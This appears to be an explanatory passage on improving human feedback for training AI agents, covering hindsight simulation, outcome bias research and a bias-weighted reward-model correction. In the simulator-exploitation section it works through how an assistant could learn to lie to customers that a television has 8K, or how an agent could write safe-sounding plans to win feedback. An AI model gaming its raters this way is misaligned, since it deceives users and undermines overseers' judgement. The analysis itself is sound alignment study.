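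Looking ahead until nine wouldn't help if the simulator had no information about the billing system. In the shopping task, working out the outcome mostly meant comparing the purchased item with a list of features. Nobody has such a list for a migration, and a simulator given only the agent's plan has roughly the same information the overseer already had.

Some developers may be able to use real consequences instead. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a method in which a "teacher" model reassesses an agent's recorded action knowing what happened next. The agent then learns to give the teacher's answer without that knowledge. This requires no simulator or human rater, but the consequences have to appear soon enough to be recorded, and someone has to bear the effects of the agent's mistakes. For database migrations, the agent would probably have to practise on copies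 of the databases.

### Whether the AI could exploit the simulator

Liang and colleagues claim that a simulator's errors give the assistant no reason to mislead people, because the errors don't depend on what the assistant says. If the simulator never reads the conversation, nothing the assistant says can change the predicted outcome. Their results with a weaker simulator partly support this. When the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, its predictions were less accurate than the larger model's, but true utility was still 0.12.

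However, independence only stops the assistant from creating errors. It can still learn to take advantage of errors that are already there. Suppose that the chance that B has 8K is p. Buying B then has an expected utility of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

C's utility is 1 if B lacks 8K, but only 1,010/1,438, or 0.70, if B has it, because B is then the cheapest suitable television. If p is the probability that B has 8K, C's expected utility is about 1 − 0.3p, so B is the better choice only if p is above about 87%.

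Suppose that half of all televisions like B have 8K, but the simulator assumes that 90% do. It will value B at 0.80 and C at 0.73, when the true values are 0 and 0.85. Training would then reward the assistant for getting customers to buy B, and the easiest way may be to say that B has 8K. This is the same lie as before, although the simulator's mistake has nothing to do with the conversation. Random errors would tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a consistent error like this one would not.

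It is also harder to keep the simulator independent of the agent's claims when the agent proposes plans. A simulator can check whether a television has 8K without seeing what the assistant said about it, but it can't simulate a migration without reading the plan. If the agent writes in the plan that it has tested the backup, the simulator may treat this claim as fact. An agent could then get better feedback by writing plans that sound safe, which is the problem hindsight simulation was supposed to solve. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the simulator only the commands the agent would run, and taking facts about the backup from the system itself.

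Even with a fully independent simulator, the rater sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming assistant might get a good rating after a mediocre result. In the shopping study, the outcome clearly mattered a great deal to people, but it was clear-cut, since the item either met their requirement or didn't. Charm could influence ratings more when an outcome is partly good and partly bad.

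### Good decisions with bad luck

Showing people an outcome can introduce outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when the result was a matter of luck. This differs from hindsight bias, which affects how predictable the result seems. A person can know exactly how risky a decision was and still think worse of it because it went badly.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and extend his life by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. Each student read two versions of this case, separated by other cases. The decision to operate was the same in both, but the outcome was good in one and bad in the other. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023),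 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

| Who decided to operate | Study | Rating if the operation succeeded | Rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

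The risk was 8% in every version, so the outcome didn't show whether the decision had been sensible. In the replication, the 44 people who said evaluators should probably or definitely ignore the outcome still rated the decision 0.75 points higher when the operation succeeded. Most of the others thought the outcome should count.

They would often be right outside the laboratory. As Baron and Hershey point out, an outcome is good evidence about a decision when the person who made it knew things that the judge doesn't. A television without 8K reflects badly on an assistant that could see the list of features, so people in the shopping task were usually fair to mark the assistant down for a bad result. But if a power cut ruins a migration that the agent had planned well, the result is weak evidence about the plan. The shopping experiments can't show how hindsight simulation would work in tasks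 like this, because luck hardly affected their results.

If the simulator produces bad luck about as often as it occurs in reality, much of this bias will average out over a large set of ratings, but each rating will be less informative. Suppose one plan succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, and an overseer sees one simulated outcome for each. If they prefer whichever plan succeeded and choose at random when the results are the same, they will pick the better plan only 55% of the time. With ten outcomes for each plan, they will pick it about 73% of the time.

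Showing overseers several simulated outcomes should therefore help, though less with rare disasters. If a plan fails once in a hundred attempts, there is a 90% chance that ten simulations will all succeed, and the overseer may conclude that the plan is safe. A summary of a thousand simulations would be more accurate, but it would again give the overseer a probability instead of a vivid outcome. If the designer instead deliberately included a failure among the ten, overseers might think failure much more likely than it is.

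The experiments give only indirect evidence about whether people would use several outcomes well. The gap in ratings between successes and failures was smaller in Baron and Hershey's study, where students saw both outcomes, than in the replication, where people saw one. Many of the students said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. This suggests that people judge more consistently when they can see that the same decision might have gone either way. But the studies also differed in their participants and in the number of cases people read, so the comparison is weak.

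Showing the outcomes of other options could make things worse. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated this choice 15.1 on average when they learned that he would have lost the gamble, and 9.3 when he would have won. Across all the gambles, the outcome of the option not taken changed ratings by about 5 points, and the outcome of the option taken changed them by about 10. Complete information about the alternatives would have helped the dishwasher customer, because B's price didn't depend on luck. But for migrations, a single lucky run of a rejected plan could make a sound choice look like a mistake.

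Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they judged the decision reduced outcome bias. Before seeing how the simulation went, an overseer could similarly read why the agent chose a plan and what risks it had identified. But a persuasive explanation from the agent can also inflate ratings, which is why developers might want to show outcomes.

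### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Hindsight simulation requires developers to collect new feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a correction that also works on feedback that people have already given. It changes an assumption in the standard way of training a reward model. That method assumes that a person who compares outputs 1 and 2 prefers the first with probability

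P(1 over 2) = logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the model assigns to the outputs, and logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter, β, describes how reliably people choose the output with the higher reward. If the rewards differ by 1, a β of 1 means people choose the better output 73% of the time. With a β of 0.05, they choose it 51% of the time, so their choices are nearly random and the reward model learns little from them.

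Developers usually use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask an AI judge how likely it is that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias. They call this probability D and set

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which β equals 0.5, and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with a D of 0.3 then has a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 has a β of 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

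Suppose four overseers compare two migration plans. Three prefer the faster one, which has no backup, and the fourth prefers the one with a backup. If the judge gives each of the first three choices a D of 0.5 and the fourth a D of 0.3, the three choices have a combined weight of 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, at the start of training, and the fourth has a weight of 0.95. The reward model will learn to favour the backup although most overseers did not. If the judge swaps the two scores, the majority will have almost sixty times the dissenter's influence, compared with three times with equal weights.

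### How much of the correction comes from the judge

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases, each with one correct and one biased answer. They simulated feedback in which the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. The larger dataset had about 29,000 questions on 29 biases, and the base model was Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Model | Correct answers |
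|---|---|
| Before training on the feedback | 42.4% |
| Trained with the same β for every comparison | about 1.8% |
| Trained with β adjusted for bias | 67.6% |

The 1.8% result shows that training can turn a three-to-one majority into a nearly absolute rule. The adjustment prevented this and left the model better than it was before training, without noticeably reducing its performance on a separate test of truthfulness. On a smaller dataset, the adjusted model answered 49.2% of questions correctly, compared with 9–10% for models with a fixed β. Its advantage over the untrained model there was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

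But guessing would be right half the time, and the judge alone could do better than the trained model. In the larger dataset, it identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. When Horter and colleagues made the biased and correct answers win equally often, the feedback contained no information about which was right, yet the adjusted model scored 82.7%. Almost all the improvement must have come from the judge. A developer with such a judge might do just as well by using its answers directly and ignoring the simulated feedback. Real overseers presumably have some knowledge that the judge lacks. The method would be more useful if it kept that knowledge while removing the bias, but the experiments don't test whether it does.

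The improvement on each bias also depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Compared with a fixed β, the adjustment improved the model by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four where it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its scores for those. This might not be possible in practice, because a developer with ordinary feedback wouldn't know which bias, if any, each comparison involved.

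Their smaller experiment also tested a simpler correction, which reduced the weight of every choice on a question likely to provoke bias, even choices by overseers who had answered it well. This did not help. It led to 9.4% correct, compared with 54.6% from judging the choices themselves. Overseers who avoid a common mistake provide the most useful feedback on that question, and the simpler correction gives their feedback less weight along with everyone else's.

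Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since an AI decides which human preferences to discount. They reply that the method does so only where decades of psychology have shown that people reason badly. This defence is reasonable for questions with a correct answer, but weaker when overseers are meant to represent the public's values, because a judge could mistake an unusual value for a bias. For example, an overseer who always prefers the slower, safer plan may be too afraid of losses or may just care more about customers' records.

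The method is also poorly suited to narrow framing. A judge can recognise a textbook fallacy from the question and the answer, but neither shows that an overseer forgot the billing system, so the judge would have to know about that system already. Because β never falls below 0, the method can at most ignore a choice, not reverse it. If all four overseers had overlooked the missing backup, a perfect judge would reduce the weight of all four choices to almost zero, and the reward model would learn nothing about backups.
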